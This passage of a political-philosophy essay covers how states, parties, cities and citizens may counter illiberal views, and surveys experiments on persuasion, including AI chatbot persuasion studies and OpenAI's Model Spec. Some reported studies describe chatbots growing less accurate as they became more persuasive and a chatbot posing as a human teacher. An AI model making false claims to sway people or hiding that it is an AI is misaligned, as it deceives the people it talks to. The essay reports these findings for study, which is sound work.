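An American governor could publish the first two claims without evidence. The post is government speech, so the party could not win a case by arguing that the governor was not neutral. The appeal not to vote for the party is riskier, since many states restrict the use of public resources for campaigning, and Greene would consider the appeal unconstitutional if the governor were using state resources to stay in power. If the governor added that hotels hosting the party could expect trouble with their licences, the post would become the kind of threat that the Court condemned in *Vullo*.

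In Germany the whole post would breach the duty of neutrality, and the leader would have to justify it. The leader could probably justify the first two claims if the party's programme or its leaders' speeches supported them, as they did in Dreyer's case, but probably could not justify the appeal about voting. In 2024 a court in Weimar held that the memorial at the former Buchenwald concentration camp could warn people about right-wing extremism and a leading AfD politician, but could not urge them not to vote for the AfD. The leader could lawfully make that appeal at a party meeting the same evening, even without giving the evidence.

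## Who should speak when the government itself may be illiberal?

The means a government builds to persuade citizens eventually pass to its successor. Suppose an education ministry writes lessons on equal citizenship, trains teachers to defend them and runs an advertising campaign. Then a party that considers Muslims unfit for citizenship wins the election. It takes over the curriculum, the advertising budget and the power to choose which groups receive grants, and the public is already used to the state telling it which beliefs are wrong.

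Brettschneider's two limits forbid the new ministers to use any of this against Muslims. But the limits are moral rules, so they restrain only officials who accept them, unless courts enforce something similar, as German courts do when ministers attack rival parties. The new ministers might not reject the limits openly. In *Under Pressure*, the political theorists Gabriele Badano and Alasia Nuti note that right-wing populist leaders often present themselves as defenders of liberal values. Marine Le Pen, for example, invoked women's rights and opposition to homophobia in her attacks on Muslims in France. A ministry could similarly describe a campaign against headscarves as democratic persuasion on behalf of women. Brettschneider thinks the state should leave headscarves alone, but his objection would not stop the ministry from using his theory.

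Critics could still use Brettschneider's theory to condemn the new ministers, but only if people outside the government can apply it and be heard.

### Rawls and Quong on containment

Rawls thought that every society, however just, would contain some views that reject democratic freedoms. In a footnote, he wrote that this gives citizens "the practical task of containing them—like war and disease", but he never explained how to do it. In *Politicizing Political Liberalism*, Badano and Nuti (2024) define containment as stopping views that conflict with basic liberal democratic values from gaining more influence.

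In 2004, the philosopher Jonathan Quong gave an early and severe account of containment. Containment aims to stop a belief from spreading, for example by restricting hate speech or by interfering when a private school teaches children that some people are not free and equal. He distinguishes it from ordinary law enforcement, which protects people's basic rights, as when police stop Klansmen from lynching someone.

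Such measures seem to violate freedom of speech and parents' rights over education. *Can Rawlsian Containment of Hateful Viewpoints Be Effective?* sets out Quong's answer that these rights rest on the ideal of people as free and equal, so they cannot include a right to act against that ideal. Freedom of religion does not permit anyone to bomb a public place, even if they sincerely believe that God commanded it. Similarly, he argues, freedom of speech does not entitle people to spread the idea that some citizens are inferior.

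As explained earlier, Brettschneider draws the opposite conclusion from the same ideal. The bomb analogy does little to settle this disagreement, because people can answer a leaflet but a bomb kills them before they can respond. Quong accepts a strong presumption against interference. He would restrict rights only when unreasonable views pose a "real threat" to the stability of liberal institutions, and he acknowledges that rulers have often abused their power to suppress opponents' ideas. *Political liberalism and the preventive containment of unreasonable beliefs and behavior* (2015) still treats his approach as worrying and argues that political liberals should pay more attention to respect and recognition.

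Quong's argument becomes more dangerous if an illiberal party takes power, because a government that accepts it can silence critics by calling them unreasonable and declaring an emergency.

### Harsh and soft containment

Philosophers call coercive measures such as hate speech bans "harsh containment". "Soft containment" usually means counterspeech, in which citizens argue with people who hold hateful views. Badano and Nuti also count school curricula and other non-repressive state measures as soft, so most of what Brettschneider calls democratic persuasion is soft containment by the state.

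*Can Rawlsian Containment of Hateful Viewpoints Be Effective?* draws a strict test for both kinds from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. The belief that a just constitution is in danger must be widespread, sincere and reasoned, and it must rest on what people can observe now, not just on memories of an earlier danger. A state that acts too early behaves like one with an official religion, but if it waits too long it may no longer be able to contain the threat.

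The article admits that a threat this advanced may be very hard to contain, because by then many supporters of hateful viewpoints may see public disapproval as part of who they are. It therefore relaxes the test to cover very plausible signs of future harm. It also warns that containment can make people doubt their institutions and let its targets pose as victims. To compare methods, it proposes counting how many people visibly spread hateful viewpoints before and after a method is used, and how many people the method exposes to containment. An argument between two friends does well on the second measure because few other people hear it.

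None of this works unless someone judges the threat without favouring a party, and an illiberal government will not do that. It may also have spread the fear it cites as evidence of danger, much as the government in Miklosi's paradox produces the agreement that is supposed to restrain it.

### Duties for citizens, parties and cities

Badano and Nuti complain that theories of democratic self-defence, including those that avoid repression, concentrate on central government. Such theories have little to offer once opponents of liberal democracy hold some government posts. Their own account has three tiers:

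1. At all times, the state may use soft measures, such as school lessons, to make illiberal views less likely to spread.
2. When liberal democracy is losing support, citizens, parties and cities have duties to defend it by soft means.
3. When there is a real threat to liberal democratic institutions, the state may also use repression, provided that people have already tried softer measures.

For the second tier, *Public Reason, Partisanship and the Containment of the Populist Radical Right* (Badano and Nuti, 2023) borrows three signs of "deconsolidation" from the political scientists Stefan Foa and Yascha Mounk: a sizeable minority stops believing in liberal democratic values, a sizeable minority is attracted to authoritarian alternatives, and at least one party or movement with real power is not committed to liberal democracy. All three must be present, but the country can still be a functioning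 democracy.

Ordinary citizens then have what Badano and Nuti call a "duty of pressure" to try to change the minds of friends, relatives and colleagues who hold unreasonable views. The duty is moral, so the state may not enforce it. It doesn't require anyone to challenge every unreasonable remark, but a person who hardly ever speaks up is at fault.

Badano and Nuti illustrate the duty with two Italians. Marco supports the Lega Nord, a right-wing populist party, and believes that Muslims cannot be equal citizens. His friend Francesca knows that he is Catholic and strongly identifies as an antifascist. She can tell him that the party's ideas resemble fascism. She can ask why he condemns Saudi Arabia for banning public Christian worship but backs a party that campaigned against new mosques in Milan. She can also point out that Pope Francis called for dialogue between Christians and Muslims.

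These methods suit Marco because he is what Badano and Nuti call "unaware" of being unreasonable. He thinks he supports liberal democracy, so the comparison with fascism might trouble him, whereas a committed fascist would dismiss it. Francesca must also listen to Marco. He may be right that the government should do more about unemployment, and she should be ready to change her own views on that, but not to accept the claim that Muslims are inferior.

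Parties have a duty to offer new programmes that could win voters back from illiberal rivals. Badano and Nuti warn against two mistakes. One is to adopt a milder version of the rival's message. Before Denmark's 2019 election, the Social Democratic leader Mette Frederiksen called Islam a "barrier to integration" and backed closing Muslim schools but not other religious schools. The other is to change nothing. Italy's Partito Democratico fell from 40.8% of the vote in the 2014 European elections to 18.9% in the 2018 national election, and for a long time afterwards commentators criticised it for failing to come up with an alternative.

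Badano and Nuti suggest that a left-wing party might consider something like the American Green New Deal, which combines clean energy with guaranteed jobs. A conservative party might revive Christian democracy, whose universal message appeals to religious voters who are uncomfortable with the radical right's exclusion of minorities. The duty may require politicians closely associated with the old programme to step aside. Parties can campaign for such policies, but Brettschneider's state cannot, because he keeps it out of disputes between reasonable policies. Its officials can tell Marco that Muslims are his equals, but they cannot campaign for a jobs programme as the state's answer to his grievances.

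Cities and other local authorities with some self-government have a duty to refuse to cooperate when an unreasonable central government passes laws that violate basic rights. If the new government in the opening example required cities to remove Muslims from public housing, they would have to refuse. When liberal democracy is losing support, cities also have a duty to promote local projects in which residents already treat one another as free and equal. Badano and Nuti advise governments that still support liberal democracy to give cities the powers they would need for this. The advice is sensible, but the next government could take those powers away unless the constitution protects them.

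Illiberal majorities can capture local governments too. In the 1950s and 1960s, many school boards in the American South resisted orders to desegregate, while the federal government defended equal citizenship. Badano and Nuti's duty does not justify that resistance, because it applies only against laws that violate basic rights. But a local majority that rejects equality will ignore this condition as easily as a national majority would ignore Brettschneider's limits.

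### Will pressure from citizens backfire?

In a review titled *Gabriele Badano and Alasia Nuti* (2025), Kevin Vallier ranks the two among the most important liberal theorists writing about populism but thinks the duties they propose could make populism worse. People rarely accept that their own views are unreasonable, so citizens who press them to do so may seem bossy and condescending. Those citizens may also mistake reasonable objections for unreasonable ones and dismiss them.

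Vallier compares the duties to the response to Covid-19. In his account, officials silenced discussion of the pandemic's origins and of whether lockdowns worked, cities restricted religious gatherings, and people shunned those who doubted the policies. He argues that this strengthened populist movements and damaged trust in public health institutions. The comparison is partly unfair, because closing a church or silencing a critic is coercive, while the duty of pressure requires people to talk and listen. Shunning sceptics is a better parallel. Francesca may intend the word "fascist" as the start of an argument, but if Marco hears it from everyone he knows, he may look for other friends.

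In their earlier article, Badano and Nuti answered a related objection by arguing that persuasion can show respect, because Francesca has to pay attention to how Marco in particular thinks and start from there. This is a good defence of a patient conversation between friends, but a weaker answer to Vallier's worry about misclassification. Someone who wants less immigration because of housing costs may accept Muslims as equals, and a zealous friend could wrongly assume that they don't.

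Vallier also objects that the book treats populism as a symptom to manage and neglects its institutional causes, such as failures over migration and economic security. This is too harsh, since Badano and Nuti want parties to respond to legitimate grievances. But in *Under Pressure* they decline to require redistribution beyond a social minimum, because reasonable people disagree about whether to go further. Vallier could fairly reply that a social minimum may not remove the grievances.

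His last objection is that the duties may achieve little if only some people fulfil them, just as one vote rarely affects an election. The analogy is imperfect, since Francesca could change Marco's mind even if nobody else in Italy tried. But Badano and Nuti expect him to change his mind only after several people have challenged him, and they offer no evidence that this would work, only a "reasonable hope" that it will.

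Oza (2025), in *Gabriele Badano and Alasia Nuti, Politicizing Political Liberalism*, begins with a more basic doubt about whether Rawls can offer guidance here. Critics say his theory leaves out the role of power in maintaining and ending injustice. Badano and Nuti respond by revising Rawls. They accept that every regime will coerce some people who find it unacceptable. They also argue that victims of severe injustice need not follow the rules of public reason and may sometimes use disruption or even violence, though they must remain reasonable in other respects. The revision makes the theory more realistic, but it adds another judgement that people can abuse, since supporters of illiberal movements often see themselves as victims too.

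### Arguing from someone else's beliefs

Francesca's appeal to the pope works only because Marco already trusts the pope. Rawls described a more systematic version called "reasoning from conjecture", in which a speaker starts from another person's religion or philosophy and tries to show that it supports a liberal conclusion. The legal scholar Schwartzman develops this idea for reasoning with some unreasonable citizens. He defends it against the charges that the speaker is insincere, practises cultural imperialism or lacks the authority to interpret someone else's faith.

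Rawls required that conjecture be "sincere and not manipulative", so speakers must admit that they do not share the beliefs they argue from. Clayton and Stevens reply that an honest speaker can still look dishonest. Believers may suspect a politician of looking for whatever reading of scripture suits liberalism. They may find it arrogant for an outsider to correct them, or think that someone who has never lived by the faith cannot understand it. Admitting disbelief can also make the politician's interest in the faith seem less genuine. Clayton and Stevens would therefore leave such arguments mainly to fellow believers, such as the Muslim scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im, who argues for constitutional democracy from within Islam.

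Baldwin Wong's *Conjecture and the Division of Justificatory Labour* defends politicians who use conjecture. His example is a 2015 speech by Bernie Sanders, a secular Jewish senator, to about 12,000 people at Liberty University, an evangelical institution. Sanders quoted the Bible to argue that Christians should find vast economic inequality intolerable, and acknowledged that he was no theologian. Most students kept their conservative views, but some praised his sincerity and a few became supporters. Clayton and Stevens respond that Judaism and Christianity are closely related, and that many listeners would have suspected a Muslim or an atheist of more bias.

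The example does not show that a state could do the same. On Wong's account, sincere politicians must be willing to abandon their liberal views if they hear strong enough reasons. Sanders can do that as an individual, but a ministry cannot offer to give up equal citizenship if a preacher wins the argument. It is therefore hard for a state to engage in conjecture with a fully open mind. Official conjecture would also leave an illiberal successor government with an office for telling Muslims what Islam really requires.

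Fellow believers avoid this problem because their standing does not depend on who governs. Clayton and Stevens suggest compensating those who do more than their share of the work, but payment from the government could make them look like its agents. In *The limits of conjecture*, Badano and Nuti criticise conjecture as a tool of persuasion, using efforts to prevent radicalisation as their case. For someone like Marco, whose politics have little connection to his theology, a long argument from Catholic doctrine would probably not address the reasons for his views.

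### Choosing the speaker

The four kinds of speaker have different strengths, and each can go wrong in a different way.

| Speaker | Authority | Reach | Main risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Represents all citizens and can speak on their behalf | The whole country, including children in school | A new government can turn the same schools, money and offices against equality |
| Party | Represents its supporters and competes for everyone else's votes | Wide, especially during elections | It may copy illiberal messages to win votes |
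| City | Represents its residents and has some legal powers | Mostly local | A local majority may reject equality, or central government may remove its powers |
| Citizen | Has only the trust of people who know them | A few people, including some who ignore officials | Many citizens together may shun people or misjudge their views |

As long as a government supports equal citizenship, it makes sense for the state to explain the reasons for rights and for citizens to do most of the arguing with individuals. Officials do not know Marco, and he has more reason to trust Francesca than a ministry. Dividing the work this way would also leave an illiberal successor with fewer means of persuading people, though the schools and public broadcasters would still give it considerable influence.

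After such a party wins, the other speakers matter more, but none of them can fully replace the state. A mayor can assure Muslim residents that the city regards them as equals, but cannot give that assurance for a country whose government denies their equality.

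## Does argument by officials or by AI change discriminatory beliefs?

Dividing persuasion among ministries, mayors and friends makes sense only if argument changes people's minds. Neither Brettschneider nor Badano and Nuti offer evidence that it does. Social scientists have tested whether persuasion reduces several kinds of prejudice, first with human speakers and more recently with AI chatbots. Chatbots suit these experiments because they can hold thousands of conversations under the same instructions and leave a transcript of each.

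The studies measure people's own beliefs, their perceptions of what others believe, or their behaviour, and these do not always change together. A landlord may still dislike gay couples but stop turning them away once he realises that his neighbours would think badly of him. That would help the couples, even though nobody had persuaded him that they are his equals.

### A ruling that changed perceptions

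In June 2015 the U.S. Supreme Court held that same-sex couples have a constitutional right to marry. Brettschneider wants the Court to teach the public the reasons for rights, so the reaction to this ruling is a useful test. The psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck studied it in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017). When they presented a favourable ruling as likely in a controlled experiment, participants thought other people were more supportive of gay marriage and became more supportive themselves.

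The real ruling had a narrower effect. Tankard and Paluck surveyed 1,063 people in five waves and found that perceived public support rose after the decision, while personal attitudes stayed the same. According to Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, the surveys covered about five months, and perceived support rose sharply among both liberals and conservatives. People may have trusted the Court to know which way public opinion was moving.

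The surveys cannot isolate the effect of the Court's arguments, because the ruling also changed the law and few people read the opinion. Still, if such a famous decision did not change personal opinions, a mayor's speech about the Klan is unlikely to convert many people. The result is more encouraging for Waldron, because an official statement might strengthen a minority's assurance by changing what people think their neighbours believe.

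### Backlash

Over a longer period, personal attitudes did change along with marriage law, though not in the same direction everywhere. Eric Hehman, a psychologist at McGill University, and his colleagues analysed about a million responses collected over 12 years by Project Implicit, a website that measures bias. Courthouse News reports that Massachusetts legalised same-sex marriage in 2004 and 34 other states followed before the federal ruling. According to the McGill Reporter, anti-gay bias was already stable or falling before states legalised same-sex marriage, and it fell about twice as fast afterwards. In the 15 states that had not legalised it themselves, bias rose immediately after the federal ruling.

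The study was observational, and states may have chosen to change their laws when local opinion was about to shift anyway. The apparent conflict with Tankard and Paluck's findings may arise because a national average can stay flat while bias falls in some states and rises in others. Hehman told Inverse that he could not explain the backlash from the data and suspected it had since evened out.

The backlash followed a legal change that a federal court imposed on reluctant states, so it is weak evidence that a speech would have the same effect. It is also little evidence for or against Billingham's fear that official pressure would alienate religious conservatives, because people could score lower on a test of anti-gay bias and still trust the government less.

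An experiment on antisemitism comes closer to testing condemnation by itself. For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a report on the Anti-Defamation League's website, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 American adults who believed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. They told one group only that the belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. A second group discussed the belief with a chatbot that gave evidence against it, and a control group chatted with an AI about working from home. On a 100-point scale, confidence in the belief fell by about four points more in the first group than in the control group, and by 13 points more in the second.

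Condemnation without reasons did not backfire on average, but it had less than a third of the effect of condemnation with evidence. This supports Brettschneider's demand that officials explain their reasons. However, the condemnation came from researchers in an anonymous survey, and it might provoke more resentment if a government issued it publicly.

### Ten minutes on a doorstep

The best-known case of human speakers reducing prejudice involved volunteers and campaign staff, not officials. In December 2014, Miami-Dade County, Florida, banned discrimination against transgender people in housing, employment and public accommodations. Two gay rights organisations feared a backlash and sent people to talk to voters at home. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla turned the campaign into an experiment, reported in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). According to PBS, 56 canvassers spoke to 501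 voters, whom the researchers had randomly assigned to a conversation about either transgender people or recycling.

The method, called deep canvassing, involves little argument. Canvassers ask voters about a time when others judged them for being different, then ask them to consider whether transgender people have similar experiences. A single conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice for at least three months. The reduction was larger than the average fall in Americans' hostility to gay people between 1998 and 2012. Voters also became more supportive of the anti-discrimination law, and remained so after the researchers showed them an ad attacking it.

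This trial matters partly because an earlier one was discredited. In 2014, Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported that similar conversations changed people's minds about same-sex marriage. Broockman and Kalla helped expose problems with the data, and the journal *Science* retracted the paper in May 2015. LaCour denied wrongdoing but said the original data no longer existed.

In 2021, Paluck and colleagues reviewed 418 experiments on reducing prejudice, published between 2007 and 2019. About three-quarters tested brief, light-touch interventions, whose long-term effects were mostly unknown. The reviewers also found signs that journals had favoured positive results, which would make the average effect look larger than it is.

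Deep canvassing is more like Francesca's conversation with Marco than a minister's speech, because the canvasser has to listen and respond to one person. This also makes it expensive, since a trained canvasser has to visit the right person for each conversation. Researchers have therefore asked whether AI could hold these conversations instead.

### How far chatbots move political opinions

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues, such as taxes, health care or immigration. They rated their agreement with a political opinion on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their ratings with those of people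 who had no persuasive conversation.

In the average condition, the chatbot moved people 9.4 points towards its position, and it moved those who had disagreed at the start 15.2 points. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Participants who talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, retained 36% to 42% of the immediate effect a month later.

It is harder to change how people vote. In a study by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025, chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates in national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Smithsonian Magazine reports that roughly 2,300 Americans rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale and explained their preference in writing. The chatbot received this explanation and then talked to the participant for about six minutes. According to The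 Spokesman-Review, about one in 25 voters in the United States began supporting the chatbot's candidate, compared with about one in ten in Canada and Poland. The effect may have been smaller in the United States because Americans had probably heard most of the arguments about Trump before.

Recent models can also out-persuade skilled people in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary internet users, winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive. But the contest took place in text, where AI can produce evidence much faster than anyone can type, so it does not show that AI would be more persuasive than a skilled politician speaking to colleagues in person.

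### Facts, tailoring and stories

Tailoring AI messages to each listener appears to add less persuasive power than many people expected. In their *Science* study, Hackenburg's team gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some cases details such as age, gender and party. This increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It also found no clear advantage for interactive messages, though Hackenburg's study, which was exceptionally large, did find one.

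Supplying information made a bigger difference. The *Science* researchers randomly assigned each chatbot one of eight strategies:

- With a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible, chatbots moved people 8.3 points.
- When the instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence, the figure rose to 10.6 points.
- Deep canvassing, and "moral reframing", which restates a position in terms of the listener's own values, worked less well than the bare instruction.

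Chatbots tended to shift people's views by about 0.3 points more for each additional checkable claim they made. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions.

Chatbots succeed by giving people something to think about, which seems like good news for Fox and other critics of rhetoric. But when told to use information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, more than anyone can weigh in nine minutes. Tsai's worry about leaving people time to think applies here too, and some participants may have yielded to the amount of evidence without judging its quality.

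Facts may also matter less when the aim is to change feelings about a group. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues looked for the parts of a conversation that predicted a change of attitude. The strongest predictor was a sequence in which the chatbot asked about the participant's experience of immigration, the participant admitted having none, and the chatbot told a concrete story about an immigrant. Purely informational exchanges did not predict change. The researchers did not assign these sequences at random, so people who were already open to persuasion may have been more willing to talk in this way. Even so, the evidence that facts persuade better than stories is much stronger for opinions about policy than for prejudice.

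### More persuasive and less accurate

Brettschneider requires official persuasion to be truthful. Hackenburg's team tested whether persuasive chatbots were, using an AI model with web search to rate 466,769 of their claims. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not, but accuracy tended to fall when persuasiveness rose:

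- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, and 78% of the time under other instructions.
- That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower.
- The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would move the listener most, and sent that reply. This made open-source chatbots 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

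The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

The chatbots' false claims do not seem to make them more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. The inaccuracy appears to be a by-product of making so many claims. A government could therefore remove the false claims without necessarily losing much persuasive power, but it would have to check what its chatbot told people. Rewarding the chatbot only for changing minds would probably make it less truthful.

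Checking a chatbot's claims may be harder on some subjects than on others. In a commentary on the election study, quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in the information models have and spread inaccuracies unevenly, even when models are instructed to be truthful. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the chatbots persuaded people equally well with true and false statements, so officials could not detect a mistake from listeners' reactions.

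### Chatbots against prejudice

Most of the issues in the *Science* study were ordinary political disputes, on which Brettschneider would not let the state take sides. Several smaller experiments come closer to his subject.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. In a second experiment, chatbots argued about this policy, about letting transgender people use the toilets that match the gender they live as, or against a higher minimum wage. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to identify each participant's most important moral values, then told GPT-4o to defend transgender rights in terms of those values. The table compares these experiments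 with the ones on undocumented immigrants and antisemitism.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect immediately afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, tuition fees | 5,198 | Support rose 15.5 percentage points | 6.9 points after five weeks |
| Chen and colleagues, transgender access | 5,267 across three issues | Support rose 6 percentage points | Not measured |
| Crabtree and colleagues, transgender rights | 2,877 | Feelings were 4 to 5 points warmer on a 100-point scale | No reliable effect after one week |
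| Costello and colleagues, undocumented immigrants | 1,108 | Prejudice fell by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect | 2.6 points lower on a 100-point scale after five weeks |
| Rabb and colleagues, antisemitic theories | 1,224 | Belief fell 13 points on a 100-point scale | About half the change remained after five to six weeks |

The largest effects are on beliefs about policies and facts. A voter can oppose cheaper tuition for undocumented immigrants without despising them, so the first result is little evidence about prejudice. In the two experiments where researchers asked directly about feelings towards transgender people or immigrants, the changes were modest, and only the effect on feelings towards immigrants lasted.

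In the antisemitism experiment, the chatbot weakened participants' belief in conspiracy theories but did not make them, as a whole, feel more favourable towards Jews. Among the 266 who began with an unfavourable view, favourability rose by about 7 points compared with the group that discussed working from home. By the researchers' main measure, about half of that change remained at the follow-up, though a simpler comparison of the groups showed no reliable difference by then.

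Antisemitic conspiracy theories may be unusually open to this treatment because they make factual claims that evidence can refute. The researchers modelled their experiment on a study of conspiracy theories in general, Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), in which 2,190 believers talked to a chatbot. The conversations reduced their belief by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. A man who thinks that wives should obey their husbands may hold no comparable factual belief for a chatbot to correct.

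The experimental evidence is also mixed on Fox's prediction that people keep values longer when they adopt them for reasons. About half the effect of conversations that relied on evidence remained after a month or more, whereas the effect of appeals to moral values in Crabtree's experiment faded within a week. But the effects of deep canvassing in Miami, which relied on personal experience, lasted at least three months. None of these experiments compared these methods on the same prejudice over the same period.

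Dropouts make some of the results less certain. In Crabtree's experiment, 12.2% of the people assigned to the chatbot left before the first set of final questions, compared with 1.5% of those who had no conversation. If the chatbot annoyed less tolerant people and they left, the remaining group would look more tolerant even if nobody had changed their mind. *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot with prewritten messages against anti-transgender prejudice and had the same problem. Its main estimates were positive, but under cautious assumptions about the dropouts, the true effect could have been zero.

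In the tuition experiment, Chen's team had some chatbots say they were AI and others pose as a teacher called Nicole. The two were equally persuasive, which should reassure anyone who wants official persuasion to be open, because a government would apparently gain nothing by hiding its use of AI.

### Hostility between parties and support for democracy

Other recent experiments have tried to reduce hostility between political opponents. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) found that a chatbot reduced polarisation among Americans over the war in Ukraine by 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted a month. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) had chatbots argue with 1,035 people against their most polarised views, and the participants' positions became less extreme. Chatbots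 that listened and acknowledged the other side reduced hostility more than those that did not.

A chatbot may be able to reduce hostility between partisans without arguing. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), researchers recruited 753 Democrats. Some spent ten minutes questioning a chatbot playing a Republican about environmental policy, while others debated cats and dogs with a chatbot or played Space Invaders. The researchers measured how warmly participants felt towards Republicans only immediately afterwards.

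Liking opponents more does not necessarily make people more committed to democracy. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) also measured support for political violence and for undemocratic tactics by one's own party. AI conversations made no meaningful difference to either. Support was already low, leaving little room for improvement, so the result does not show that chatbots would fail with people who favour violence. Still, a fall in polarisation is poor evidence of success against the views that worry Badano and Nuti.

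### From opinions to actions

Hardly any of this research measures behaviour. Crabtree's team asked participants whether they would sign a petition, share messages or discuss transgender rights with friends, but people who say they will sign a petition often never do. Participants' stated willingness rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, more than their attitudes did, but this effect too was unreliable a week later.

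Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found in two experiments with 17,950 responses that AI could change what people do. But political action differs from the everyday conduct that creates a Hateful Society. To learn whether persuasion reduces discrimination, researchers would have to follow landlords, employers and police officers after the conversation and see how they treated people. None of the chatbot experiments on prejudice did so.

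### People the experiments miss

Democratic persuasion is partly meant for people like Barry Black, who are the least likely to appear in these samples. Most participants were paid online survey-takers. In the antisemitism experiment, the chatbot was less effective with the quarter of participants who believed most strongly in such theories overall. In Crabtree's experiment, people who put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity changed their attitudes less. The chatbot was told to appeal to each person's own values, but it emphasised fairness most in about nine out of ten conversations.

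People who receive no payment may not take part. Chen's team spent about $200 on social media advertisements inviting people to talk to their chatbot. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and produced 55 conversations in which the person typed anything. When the researchers offered a dollar, 59% of those who opened the chat still said nothing. Someone who distrusts the government would presumably be even less willing to talk to its chatbot. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, adds that participants may have seen the AI as more neutral because they encountered it in a scientific study.

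These difficulties cast doubt on the claim that chatbots persuade cheaply. Chen's team estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for a video advertisement. They assumed that the chatbot would work as well in real life as in the survey, but that the advertisement would keep only 1% of its effect, the lowest figure given by any of the 12 experts they consulted. The median expert expected 14%, which would reduce the advertisement's cost to about $7 per persuaded voter, so the chatbot may well be the more expensive choice.

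Almost all the experiments tested a single conversation and followed people for weeks at most, whereas a state can teach children for a decade and mark the same holiday every year. Repeating a message might strengthen its effect, or people might learn to ignore it. Chen's team expects chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to trust them. The only evidence here that covers many years is Hehman's on marriage law, and it cannot separate the effect of what governments said from the effect of letting gay couples marry, which gave their neighbours the chance to see such marriages firsthand.

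## What are AI models now allowed to argue for?

In most of those experiments, researchers told the chatbot to persuade. In ordinary use, how readily a chatbot argues depends partly on its developer's rules and sometimes on a government's. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their rules at length. The United States and China have adopted rules on what values a language model may express.

One way to compare the four sets of rules is to ask how each applies when someone tells a general-purpose chatbot that women should not vote. This view conflicts with even Billingham's thin ideal of equality, and Brettschneider would want a state to argue against it. None of the rules discusses this remark, so the answers below apply their general wording.

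### OpenAI: disagree, but do not persuade

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, an early version included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Later versions are more complicated.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) barred its models from steering users towards any agenda of their own, including by leaving out viewpoints or refusing to discuss controversial subjects. On most moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, a model should set out the main positions without choosing one. It should do the same for higher taxes on the rich and affirmative action. But if someone asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the model should "clearly state" that these are wrong, because they violate fundamental human rights.

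Women's suffrage probably belongs in the same category as slavery in this scheme, since the Universal Declaration of Human Rights calls for equal suffrage. The model should therefore tell the user plainly that women should be able to vote, but not campaign for it. Where there is no valid opposing view, OpenAI wanted models to avoid false neutrality but also not to "offer blanket condemnation or try to persuade the user". This resembles Brettschneider's publicity argument, except that his argument goes on from explaining to persuading.

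The rules change if the user asks for an argument. Someone who writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind" should get a case for taxes, so a user who says the same about women's suffrage should presumably get a case for it. But the model may not tailor political persuasion to an individual. In one of the Spec's examples, a 41-year-old father of two daughters asks the model to talk him out of voting for a candidate. The model may give him information relevant to a parent, but must keep its persuasive arguments general, because otherwise anyone could pose as the person they wanted to manipulate. Hackenburg found that tailoring adds little, so this restriction probably doesn't make the model much less persuasive.

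A user might instead ask for an essay against women's suffrage. OpenAI wanted models to argue from any point on the spectrum of opinion, and gave a qualified defence of Stalin's leadership as an acceptable answer. It also banned content that demeans people because of their gender, except in a critical or educational setting. A model could explain what opponents of suffrage argued in 1910 without breaking this ban. A new pamphlet calling women unfit to vote would probably break it, but it is less clear whether a politely worded essay about household representation would.

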